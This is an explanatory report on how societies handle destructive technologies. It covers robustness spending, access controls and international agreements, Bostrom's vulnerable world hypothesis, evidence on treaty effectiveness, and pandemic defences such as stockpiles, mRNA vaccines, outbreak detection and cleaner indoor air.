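# Handling destructive technologies: defences, access controls and international agreements

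## The three kinds of response and how to tell whether they work

A destructive technology is one that could let a state, a small group or one person kill very many people or do comparable damage. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the familiar examples. Other technologies became dangerous by accident or through a change of user. Chemists developed refrigerants to keep food cold, and these thinned the ozone layer. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help someone repair them or exploit them. Societies have dealt with destructive technologies by spending on defences, restricting access, and making international agreements on what nobody may do. Most policies combine these three responses, which fail in different ways.

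### Defences, restrictions and agreements

Robustness investment is spending that makes an attack or accident less likely to cause harm, or reduces the harm it causes, no matter who holds the technology. For example, a sprinkler system works on both arson and toaster fires, so the building's owner doesn't need to predict who might want to burn it down.

An access control is a law, treaty or company rule that limits who may obtain a particular material, device, piece of software or service. A pharmacist who refuses to hand over morphine without a prescription is applying one. Another example is an export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Access controls work best where there is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or a small set of suppliers that anyone who wants the technology must rely on. The chokepoint can be something other than the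 technology itself. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of a 2006 American law on internet gambling, which stopped US banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites but did not restrict the gambling itself. Determined gamblers could get round the law, but a market aimed at Americans did not grow.

A general agreement is an international commitment that governs a whole class of technology or conduct rather than single items or buyers. One example is the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, this form of agreement provides obligations that bind under international law, a governing body and permanent secretariat to oversee them, and room to add protocols later. The convention's members added one on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012.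 The drawbacks are that negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable text, and that the burdens come years before any benefit.

Countries need an agreement as well as their own access controls because buyers can go to a country that has none. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about DNA suppliers, who could become a safe haven for dangerous customers in any country that doesn't regulate them. An agreement also needs verification, which is how its parties check that the others comply. They can use inspectors, satellite photographs and trade records.

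Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and, at higher enrichment, bombs. A rule that keeps a dual-use technology from a terrorist group (one kind of non-state actor, a person or group that acts without a government) usually keeps it from some honest users too, or at least delays them with paperwork. Defences mostly avoid this problem. Whether a society can rely on them depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to cause a given harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) judge in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and run than to stop, so the balance in that case favours offence.

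Defences can also unsettle relations between states. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear power with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation. A leading power that expects its rivals to build such a defence may feel pressure to attack before they finish it.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology appeared that the ordinary responses could not contain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it.

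Bostrom's main illustration starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the great difficulty of making either created a chokepoint. Bostrom imagines a world without that chokepoint, where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but somebody else would have found the method. Governments could have confiscated glass, but shards of it would have lain about for decades. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. This makes the real world's luck look narrower, because the barrier was the material rather than the energy.

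The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation almost certain, unless the world has moved well away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably watch and stop every individual or small group on their territory. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary in the usual human ways, so many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than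 double the combined death toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could open such a vulnerability:

- In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual carries it out. Ease and destructiveness trade off here. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive; if the same five people in the same year can make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably does not.
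- In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors, usually states, can do devastating harm and have an incentive to do it. A nuclear standoff in which whoever fires first survives would be an example.
- In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.
- In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off by mistake. Bostrom's reminder that experts miscalculate is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, where the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

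Bostrom sees four ways to stabilise a world like this: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He finds selective restraint more sensible, and would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build. More broadly, he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

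The historical record gives some support to selective restraint. In Sandberg's survey, bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, or have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective. Some evasion was tolerable when Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, but it is not tolerable for a technology that could cause a disaster if misused once.

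That leaves policing and governance. For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of global output. Domestic surveillance does not help much with Type-2a dangers, because the states doing the watching are the problem, so for these he wants an institution that can forbid the destructive use and inspect as intrusively as necessary.

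### Is the remedy worse?

The main objection to Bostrom's proposal is that a government that can watch everyone, or a global body that can overrule every state, could itself do enormous harm. He states much of this objection himself. Total surveillance would help despots put down rebellions and help an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also grants that stronger domestic control could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting.

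He replies that he is offering one reason in favour of these powers, to be weighed against others, rather than an overall verdict. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves that probability open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He argues that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a published laboratory result might be misused within days. He also argues that good design could reduce the risk of abuse, for example by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates and by showing officials only what they need, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

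The point about timing is hard to dismiss, but acting on it would mean building the surveillance apparatus before anyone can say which technology it is for, based on a probability that nobody has estimated. A bad government could abuse that apparatus without any new invention. Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder than his panopticon. He would begin with better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, background checks in certain laboratories, and stricter know-your-customer rules for biotech suppliers. These are ordinary access controls, and he warns that they would cover only some of the cases and perhaps only for a while.

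Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that devastating capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He suspects that much of the disagreement about how freely to pursue science comes from people assuming one hypothesis or the other. He also observes that whether a "recipe for ruin", as he calls it, exists depends on more than physics. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on what antibodies people's immune systems can make. If that is right, a society can sometimes stop a technology from being devastating by preparing for it. Nielsen thinks markets will not pay for enough of this preparation because safety is largely a public good, which means that whoever buys it also protects many others who pay nothing.

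In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden asks for solutions that minimise the combined harm from destructive technologies and pervasive surveillance, and notes that nobody has explored the question in much depth. One idea is to monitor things instead of people. That works if every dangerous technology needs some traceable material, so he asks whether any could plausibly spread purely as information. Another idea is monitoring that detects a specific activity, such as building a bomb, and records nothing else, perhaps in a form that lets citizens verify this limit. Finnveden can imagine physical defences against a deadly pandemic, but he does not know what would be a cheap defence against a nuclear bomb going off nearby.

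How urgent this is depends on what comes out of the urn next. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they list the destructive technologies that might arrive with it:

- New bioweapons head the list. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe, and an engineered pathogen could spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infects.
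- Drone swarms could become weapons of mass destruction. By their arithmetic, one insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so someone could build the swarm in secret.
- Nuclear arsenals could grow by orders of magnitude if the world's industrial base did.
- Atomically precise manufacturing, a still hypothetical way of assembling almost any stable structure by guiding individual molecules, could produce the other weapons on the list and new ones such as mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror-image molecules against which natural immunity has little power.

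These are forecasts, and they depend on a contestable claim about how fast AI will speed up research. The items also increase danger in different ways. Cheaper gene synthesis lets more people obtain a weapon, while a bigger nuclear arsenal makes each use more destructive but leaves the number of possible users about the same.

### A simple model of harm

A short formula keeps these differences apart:

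expected yearly harm = people with access × chance that each attempts an attack in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Access control reduces the number of people who can use a technology. Robustness investment lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. For example, a patched computer makes the attempt fail, and a vaccine stockpile limits the damage. General agreements can lower the chance of an attempt by attaching penalties and shame to a class of conduct, and they can reduce the number of people with access by committing every government to the same licensing rules. The preventive policing Bostrom has in mind mainly lowers the chance of success, by stopping attempts under way, and to a lesser extent the chance that anyone tries.

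The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 million people have access to a technology, one person per million attempts an attack each year, 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. That gives one attempt a year, one successful attack every ten years on average, and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose the technology gets cheaper and ten times as many people have access to it.

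| Invented case | People with access | Attempts per million people a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Access grows tenfold | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Better prevention alone compensates | 10 million | 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fewer attempts alone compensate | 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
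| Damage limitation alone compensates | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevention and damage limitation share the work | 10 million | 1 | 5% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Together, the other three factors have to fall by a factor of ten to keep the risk the same. If all three fell equally, each would have to drop to a little under half its old value. The speed of the change matters as much as its size, because access to software can grow tenfold in months and few defences improve that fast. This is why the AI policy researcher Helen Toner stresses the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability.

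The formula does not account for differences among people with access. The next 9 million users may be less skilled than the first million, which lowers the chance of success, or less carefully vetted, which raises the chance of an attempt. The formula also fits individuals better than states. A Type-2a standoff may involve only two actors, and the important factor is the incentive each faces.

Expected deaths are also a poor guide to the risk of outright collapse. In the formula, halving the number of attempts halves the harm, but Bostrom thinks a policy that halved the apocalyptic residual (the people willing to attack) would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and he treats that number as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Halving the attackers helps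 only if the number required lies between the old total and half of it. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so if the uncertainty spans four such ranges, the risk falls by roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent.

### Why success is hard to see

Defences against rare attacks are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe the attacks they prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that successful attacks arrive at random, once every ten years on average. Even if the government does nothing, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a decade will pass without one. If a new defence halves the rate, that chance rises to about 61 per cent. Ten peaceful years are therefore weak evidence that the defence works, since they are only about 1.6 times as likely with it as without it. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about sixty years without a successful attack, and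 the technology is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

Evaluators therefore mostly measure a policy's more immediate results, such as weapons destroyed, material under guard, suspicious orders refused, and days from an outbreak to its detection. Each of these measures bears on only one factor in the formula. Refusing an order reduces access only if the buyer cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

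Treaties are also hard to evaluate because states choose which ones to join. A government that never wanted a weapon loses nothing by renouncing it, so even its perfect compliance is not evidence that the treaty had an effect. Several of the bans that Sandberg counts as more successful seem to fit this pattern. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification, but the cloud seeding tried during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and nobody has yet made weather modification militarily useful. Most countries condemned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg attributes the success of that restriction simply to very low demand. A 1995 protocol against blinding lasers is a slightly better case. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. However, interest in such weapons appears low anyway, and armed forces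 have developed dazzling devices that partly get round the ban.

### What studies of treaties have found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to measure the effects of treaties across every field. Hoffman, who led the work, writes in Democracy Without Borders that it took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a statistical meta-analysis.

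Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not. Some may even have backfired. *More harm than good*, a Down To Earth news report on the review, says the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to a rise in child labour. That claim needs caution, since countries that ratify a convention change in many other ways over the same years.

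The most useful finding for anyone drafting a treaty is that treaties with enforcement mechanisms are an exception to the general failure, according to the review's summary. Hoffman and colleagues doubt the value of treaties that neither regulate trade or finance nor contain such mechanisms. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, which summarises the review, describes enforcement as the main thing negotiators can change to improve results. It adds that the treaties that do have an effect work more through socialisation and norms than through long-term legal processes.

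The review's results apply only to a limited extent to weapons and other destructive technologies. The world has more than 250,000 treaties and the review found 224 usable studies, so its sample consists of treaties whose effects somebody could count. Annual statistics record trade flows but not averted biological attacks. Comparisons between members and non-members can also understate the effect of a treaty that works by changing norms, because the norm may spread to countries that never signed. And an average over many fields cannot show what any single treaty did, including the much-studied question of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept states from building nuclear weapons.

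In its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team planned to compare treaties by the strength of their enforcement, counting penalties, fines and public shaming. The result on enforcement has a weakness, because nobody assigned those mechanisms at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, enforcement partly reflects their commitment rather than causing it. Poirier and Hoffman, in their brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, write only that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

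Hoffman also thinks a treaty needs more than enforcement. In 2015 he and John-Arne Røttingen proposed that treaties with social aims require incentives that match the members' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and well-funded groups that push for implementation. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* applied that framework to an international code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Eleven months after the code was adopted, and again after four years, most of the informed people researchers questioned in four rich countries reported no significant policy change as a direct result. Those countries had an interest in continuing to recruit. By the same reasoning, a ban on a weapon few states want has an initial advantage over a limit on a profitable dual-use technology.

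## Defences against pandemics: stockpiles, vaccines, early detection and clean air

Pandemic defence is the clearest example of investing in robustness, because respirators and vaccines work the same way whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. They also still work after someone has evaded the screening of synthetic DNA orders or broken the Biological Weapons Convention. COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, so even a partial defence could be worth a lot.

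More people may soon be able to start an outbreak on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Governments can spend on four main defences against pandemics. Stocks of masks and drugs protect people in the first weeks, and vaccines limit the damage later. With cleaner indoor air, each infected person passes the disease to fewer others. Early detection doesn't protect people by itself, but it gives governments more time to use the other three.

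### Stockpiles of drugs and masks

A stockpile covers the weeks or months before factories can meet a sudden demand. Manufacturers always make masks because hospitals use them every day, but many biodefence drugs, such as anthrax antitoxins, have no ordinary customers. A company that develops one has to hope that the government will still want it years later.

After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the US government tried to create a market for countermeasures against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy them and allowed the health department to promise to buy products that regulators had not yet licensed.

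The department awarded the first large contract in November 2004, promising a small Californian firm, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. A guaranteed purchase does little to help a small firm survive the years of development before it has anything to deliver. In the same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for development. BioShield went on to buy anthrax and botulism antitoxins and a smallpox drug, but they have not been tested in an attack.

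Smallpox has not spread naturally since 1977, and the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most Americans have no immunity. In 2001 the country held about 15 million doses of smallpox vaccine, all decades old. That November the government ordered 155 million more for $428 million, or less than $3 a dose, and within a few years it had enough for the whole population. The vaccine contains a live virus that can harm people with weak immune systems, so in 2007 the government also ordered 20 million doses of a safer one, now sold as Jynneos, for about $500 million.

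Jynneos also protects against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in May 2022. By then about 20 million doses had expired, and the American stockpile had roughly 2,400 usable ones. The government owned far more vaccine in bulk form, but it was in Denmark and not yet in vials.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of fine particles) from its stockpile, and it never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, along with 30 million looser surgical masks. The health department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirators in a year, so the 12 million would have lasted a little over a day.

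By the same arithmetic, replacing all 85 million after 2009 would have provided only about ten days' supply. The failure to restock, which people often blame for the shortage, was therefore only part of the problem. To get through a severe pandemic, a country needs factories that can increase production quickly, or reusable respirators whose filters last for months. Money was also tight. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, anthrax vaccine had taken close to half of the stockpile's annual budget for much of the previous decade.

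A government can also stockpile the wrong drug. Britain spent £424 million on the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). In 2014, after years of pressing for the manufacturer's full trial reports, a Cochrane review team found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Defenders of the purchase cite studies of the 2009 pandemic in which patients who took such drugs died less often. But doctors had chosen who got the drugs, so the treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways.

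### From sequence to vaccine

Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared, so the aim is to make one quickly once it does. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers can design one as soon as they have the virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus.

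In early January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 in a public database. David Reddy, head of the drug industry's international federation, told KBIA that this early access was part of the reason vaccines came so quickly (*There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, 2026).

| Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Scientists publish the sequence |
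| 16 March | 65 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | 125 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | 198 | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin their large trials |
| 9 November | 303 | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| 2 December | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December | 335 | The United States authorises it |

The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, saved time by running steps in parallel that companies normally take one after another. A firm usually waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most candidates fail and the line would be wasted. Warp Speed paid for manufacturing in advance and spread the risk over six candidates that used three different technologies. It had committed roughly $18 billion by the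 end of 2020. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it had a $1.95 billion order for its first 100 million doses.

Covid-19 vaccines arrived quickly partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and already knew which protein to target. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough trial volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. The same programme would be slower against a new virus from an unfamiliar family, or one that officials had nearly contained.

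Administrative steps also took time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its results. The delay may have come from a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Delivery was slow too, with about 2.8 million Americans receiving a first dose by the end of December, against a target of 20 million. Even so, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use.

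In 2021 the G7 governments adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In 2020 that would have meant a vaccine by 20 April, when the worldwide count of confirmed deaths was about 170,000. The plan is to develop prototype vaccines in advance for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, so developers only have to insert the new virus's sequence. Regulators and factories would also prepare for the switch beforehand.

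The table shows that Pfizer's large trial alone took 105 days from start to first result, which suggests how hard the 100-day target is to meet. A vaccine could meet it only if regulators allowed some use before a full trial had shown that the vaccine prevents disease, relying on earlier data from the prototype. That may be reasonable for health workers near an outbreak, but it is harder to defend for a billion healthy people.

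The United States has withdrawn from much of the work on mRNA, the fastest vaccine technology. In May 2025 its health department cancelled contracts worth up to $766 million for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and in August BARDA began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways and that viruses can mutate to escape them. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer and accounted for most of the lives saved. The department said it would move money to other vaccine types, including ones made from whole viruses, which manufacturers generally have to grow first.

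The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, agreed in December 2025 to put about $54 million into a late-stage trial of the bird-flu vaccine. The money keeps one candidate in development but does not replace BARDA as a funder.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, raising the alarm two weeks earlier means that about one-eleventh as many people are infected at that point (2 to the power of 3.5 is 11.3). Contact tracing might cope with 200 cases in a city but would be hopeless with 2,200.

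BioWatch, the first big American investment in detection, was designed to detect attacks rather than epidemics. It began in 2003 and draws air through filters in more than 30 urban areas. Technicians usually collect the filters once a day and test them in a laboratory for genetic material from a short list of agents such as anthrax. Results arrive 12 to 36 hours after a release, which could still be soon enough to save lives, because antibiotics work best against anthrax before symptoms begin.

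In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect. The department had never set performance requirements tied to the attacks it wanted to detect. Between 2003 and 2014 the system produced 149 positive results, none of them from an attack. Some came from naturally occurring, harmless relatives of the listed bacteria. In 2014 the department cancelled an automated replacement after its lifetime cost was estimated at $5.8 billion. In 2021 the department's inspector general found that BioWatch operated in only 22 of the 50 states.

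BioWatch may have detected no real attacks because there were none, so its record does not show that it would miss one. The auditors' criticism is more serious, because the department could have measured the system's sensitivity without waiting for an attack. BioWatch would also be little use against a disease carried in by an airline passenger.

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early because infected people often shed viral material before they feel ill or see a doctor. One sample from a treatment works can represent a million people. Most programmes look for known pathogens, but a laboratory can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for anything unfamiliar. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in several London sewage samples, and health officials offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine before doctors had found any cases of paralysis.

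Unknown viruses are harder to find. A new respiratory virus may make up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal to detect it, and an unfamiliar sequence does not prove that a virus is dangerous. Samples from patients contain more virus and come with a record of symptoms. Laboratories discovered the new coronavirus by sequencing samples from pneumonia patients in Wuhan. But this method works only once somebody is ill enough to seek care and a doctor decides to send a sample. The two methods complement each other, and both depend on officials acting on the results. Scientists published the coronavirus sequence in January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases, yet most governments made little use of February to prepare.

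### What cleaner air could do

Ventilation dilutes the infectious particles that people breathe out. Engineers measure it in air changes per hour, the number of times each hour that a room receives its own volume of clean air. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can have a similar effect without bringing in cold outside air, so engineers measure their effect in equivalent air changes.

The standard estimate of what this achieves is the Wells-Riley equation, given here in the form used in *Direct estimates of absolute ventilation and estimated Mycobacterium tuberculosis transmission risk*:

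P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that one susceptible person in the room becomes infected, and I is the number of infectious people, each of whom gives off q quanta of infection an hour. A quantum is a dose defined so that if people breathe in an average of one each, about 63 per cent of them become infected. The volume of air a susceptible person breathes in an hour is p, the time spent in the room is t, and the volume of clean air supplied each hour is Q.

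If one infectious person gives off 25 quanta an hour in a 150 m³ room, and the others each breathe 0.5 m³ an hour and stay for two hours, then Iqpt is 1 × 25 × 0.5 × 2 = 25. At 2 air changes an hour, Q is 300 m³ an hour, so the exponent is −25/300 and each person's risk is about 8 per cent. At 12 air changes, Q is 1,800 m³ an hour and the risk is about 1.4 per cent. With 20 susceptible people in the room, the expected number of new infections drops from 1.6 to about 0.3. If most transmission happened in rooms like this, that drop would turn a growing epidemic into a shrinking one.

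The result depends heavily on q. *Effects of purifiers on the airborne transmission of droplets inside a bus* reports estimates from 1.25 to 30,840 quanta an hour for tuberculosis, and about 970 from an analysis of one COVID-19 case. The last column below uses the COVID-19 figure.

| Air changes an hour | Clean air, m³ an hour | Risk at 25 quanta an hour | Risk at 970 quanta an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
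| 2 | 300 | 8.0% | 96% |
| 5 | 750 | 3.3% | 73% |
| 12 | 1,800 | 1.4% | 42% |

Better air gives much less protection to someone who spends two hours with a very infectious person. The equation also treats the air as perfectly mixed, so it gives the person in the next chair the same risk as someone across the room. It ignores infection by touch and assumes that nobody wears a mask or has immunity. It also assumes that the infectious person has been there long enough for the particles to reach a steady level. *An estimation of airborne SARS-CoV-2 infection transmission risk in New York City* points out that this is wrong for a customer on a short visit.

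The recommended ventilation rate for hospital rooms holding tuberculosis patients is twelve air changes an hour, according to *Natural Ventilation for the Prevention of Airborne Contagion*. Few offices or schools come close to that rate, but ultraviolet light might provide equivalent protection cheaply. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim them across the top of a room and let rising air carry particles through the beam. Far-UVC lamps use shorter wavelengths, around 222 nanometres. Their light barely penetrates the living cells of the skin and eyes but passes easily into viruses, which are much smaller, so it can shine throughout an occupied room.

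*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of four far-UVC ceiling lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff empty used mouse cages, which releases a mouse virus harmless to people into the air. The researchers ran the lamps in alternate weeks for four months. With the lamps on, the infectious virus in their air samples fell by 99.8 per cent. Their most cautious estimate is that the lamps were equivalent to about 1,500 air changes an hour, with an uncertainty range of 200 to 3,600. They took only 20 measurements, in a room with uneven airflow, and did not measure illness.

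### What happened in occupied buildings

Trials that count sick people have found much smaller effects, or none. The largest (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*) compared 91 English care homes, about half of which had portable HEPA filters (which trap very fine particles) in bedrooms and communal rooms. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter in homes with filters and 1.04 in homes without. The adjusted ratio was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.33, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of a third.

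Air scientists objected that the filters were too weak. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech independently calculate that the filters gave one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. Allen also complains that the trial counted filters as in use if they were running at only 20 per cent of checks. This complaint seems weaker, because Hay and colleagues report that the typical resident's filter was in use on 97 per cent of days. The bedroom units ran on their quietest setting, and the team doubts that residents would have put up with the noise and draught of stronger ones. If the team is right, noise and draught would also limit how well such filters could work outside the trial.

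The Wells-Riley arithmetic suggests another reason for a small effect. Suppose the filters raised a room from 2 to 4 air changes an hour, which roughly halves the risk in the example above, and a third of residents' infections came through shared room air. The rest would come through touch or close contact, which is plausible where staff help people wash and eat. Total infections would then fall by only about a sixth, whereas Hay and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving. Both assumptions are guesses, and the team knows of no data on how much each route contributes.

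Conventional ultraviolet light did about as well. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues switched lamps on and off in the common areas of four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. They counted 227 infections during the periods with light and 248 without, a rate ratio of 0.91 that could easily be due to chance. Another analysis found 12 per cent fewer infections a week, an effect of believable size, but it deserves less weight because they had not planned it in advance.

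Schools have produced similarly uncertain results. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) compared real purifiers with fake ones in 200 American classrooms. The four real purifiers in each room added nearly three air changes an hour to the usual 3.3. They appeared to halve the odds of high virus levels, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.08 to 3.25) includes no effect. The air in rooms with real purifiers contained about one fewer kind of virus. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reported that pupils in a Swiss school had 13 absences for respiratory infections with air cleaners running and 22 without, too few to show whether the cleaners helped.

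The most striking result for far-UVC in occupied buildings comes from a Danish study, but it is hard to believe as it stands. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten care homes providing usual care with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88 per cent lower than under usual care in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were only 31 per cent lower in the home with more lamps, a reduction that could be due to chance, although adding lamps should not weaken the effect. The homes were not randomly assigned, and the one with the larger reduction cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its affiliations, and the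 team calls the results preliminary.

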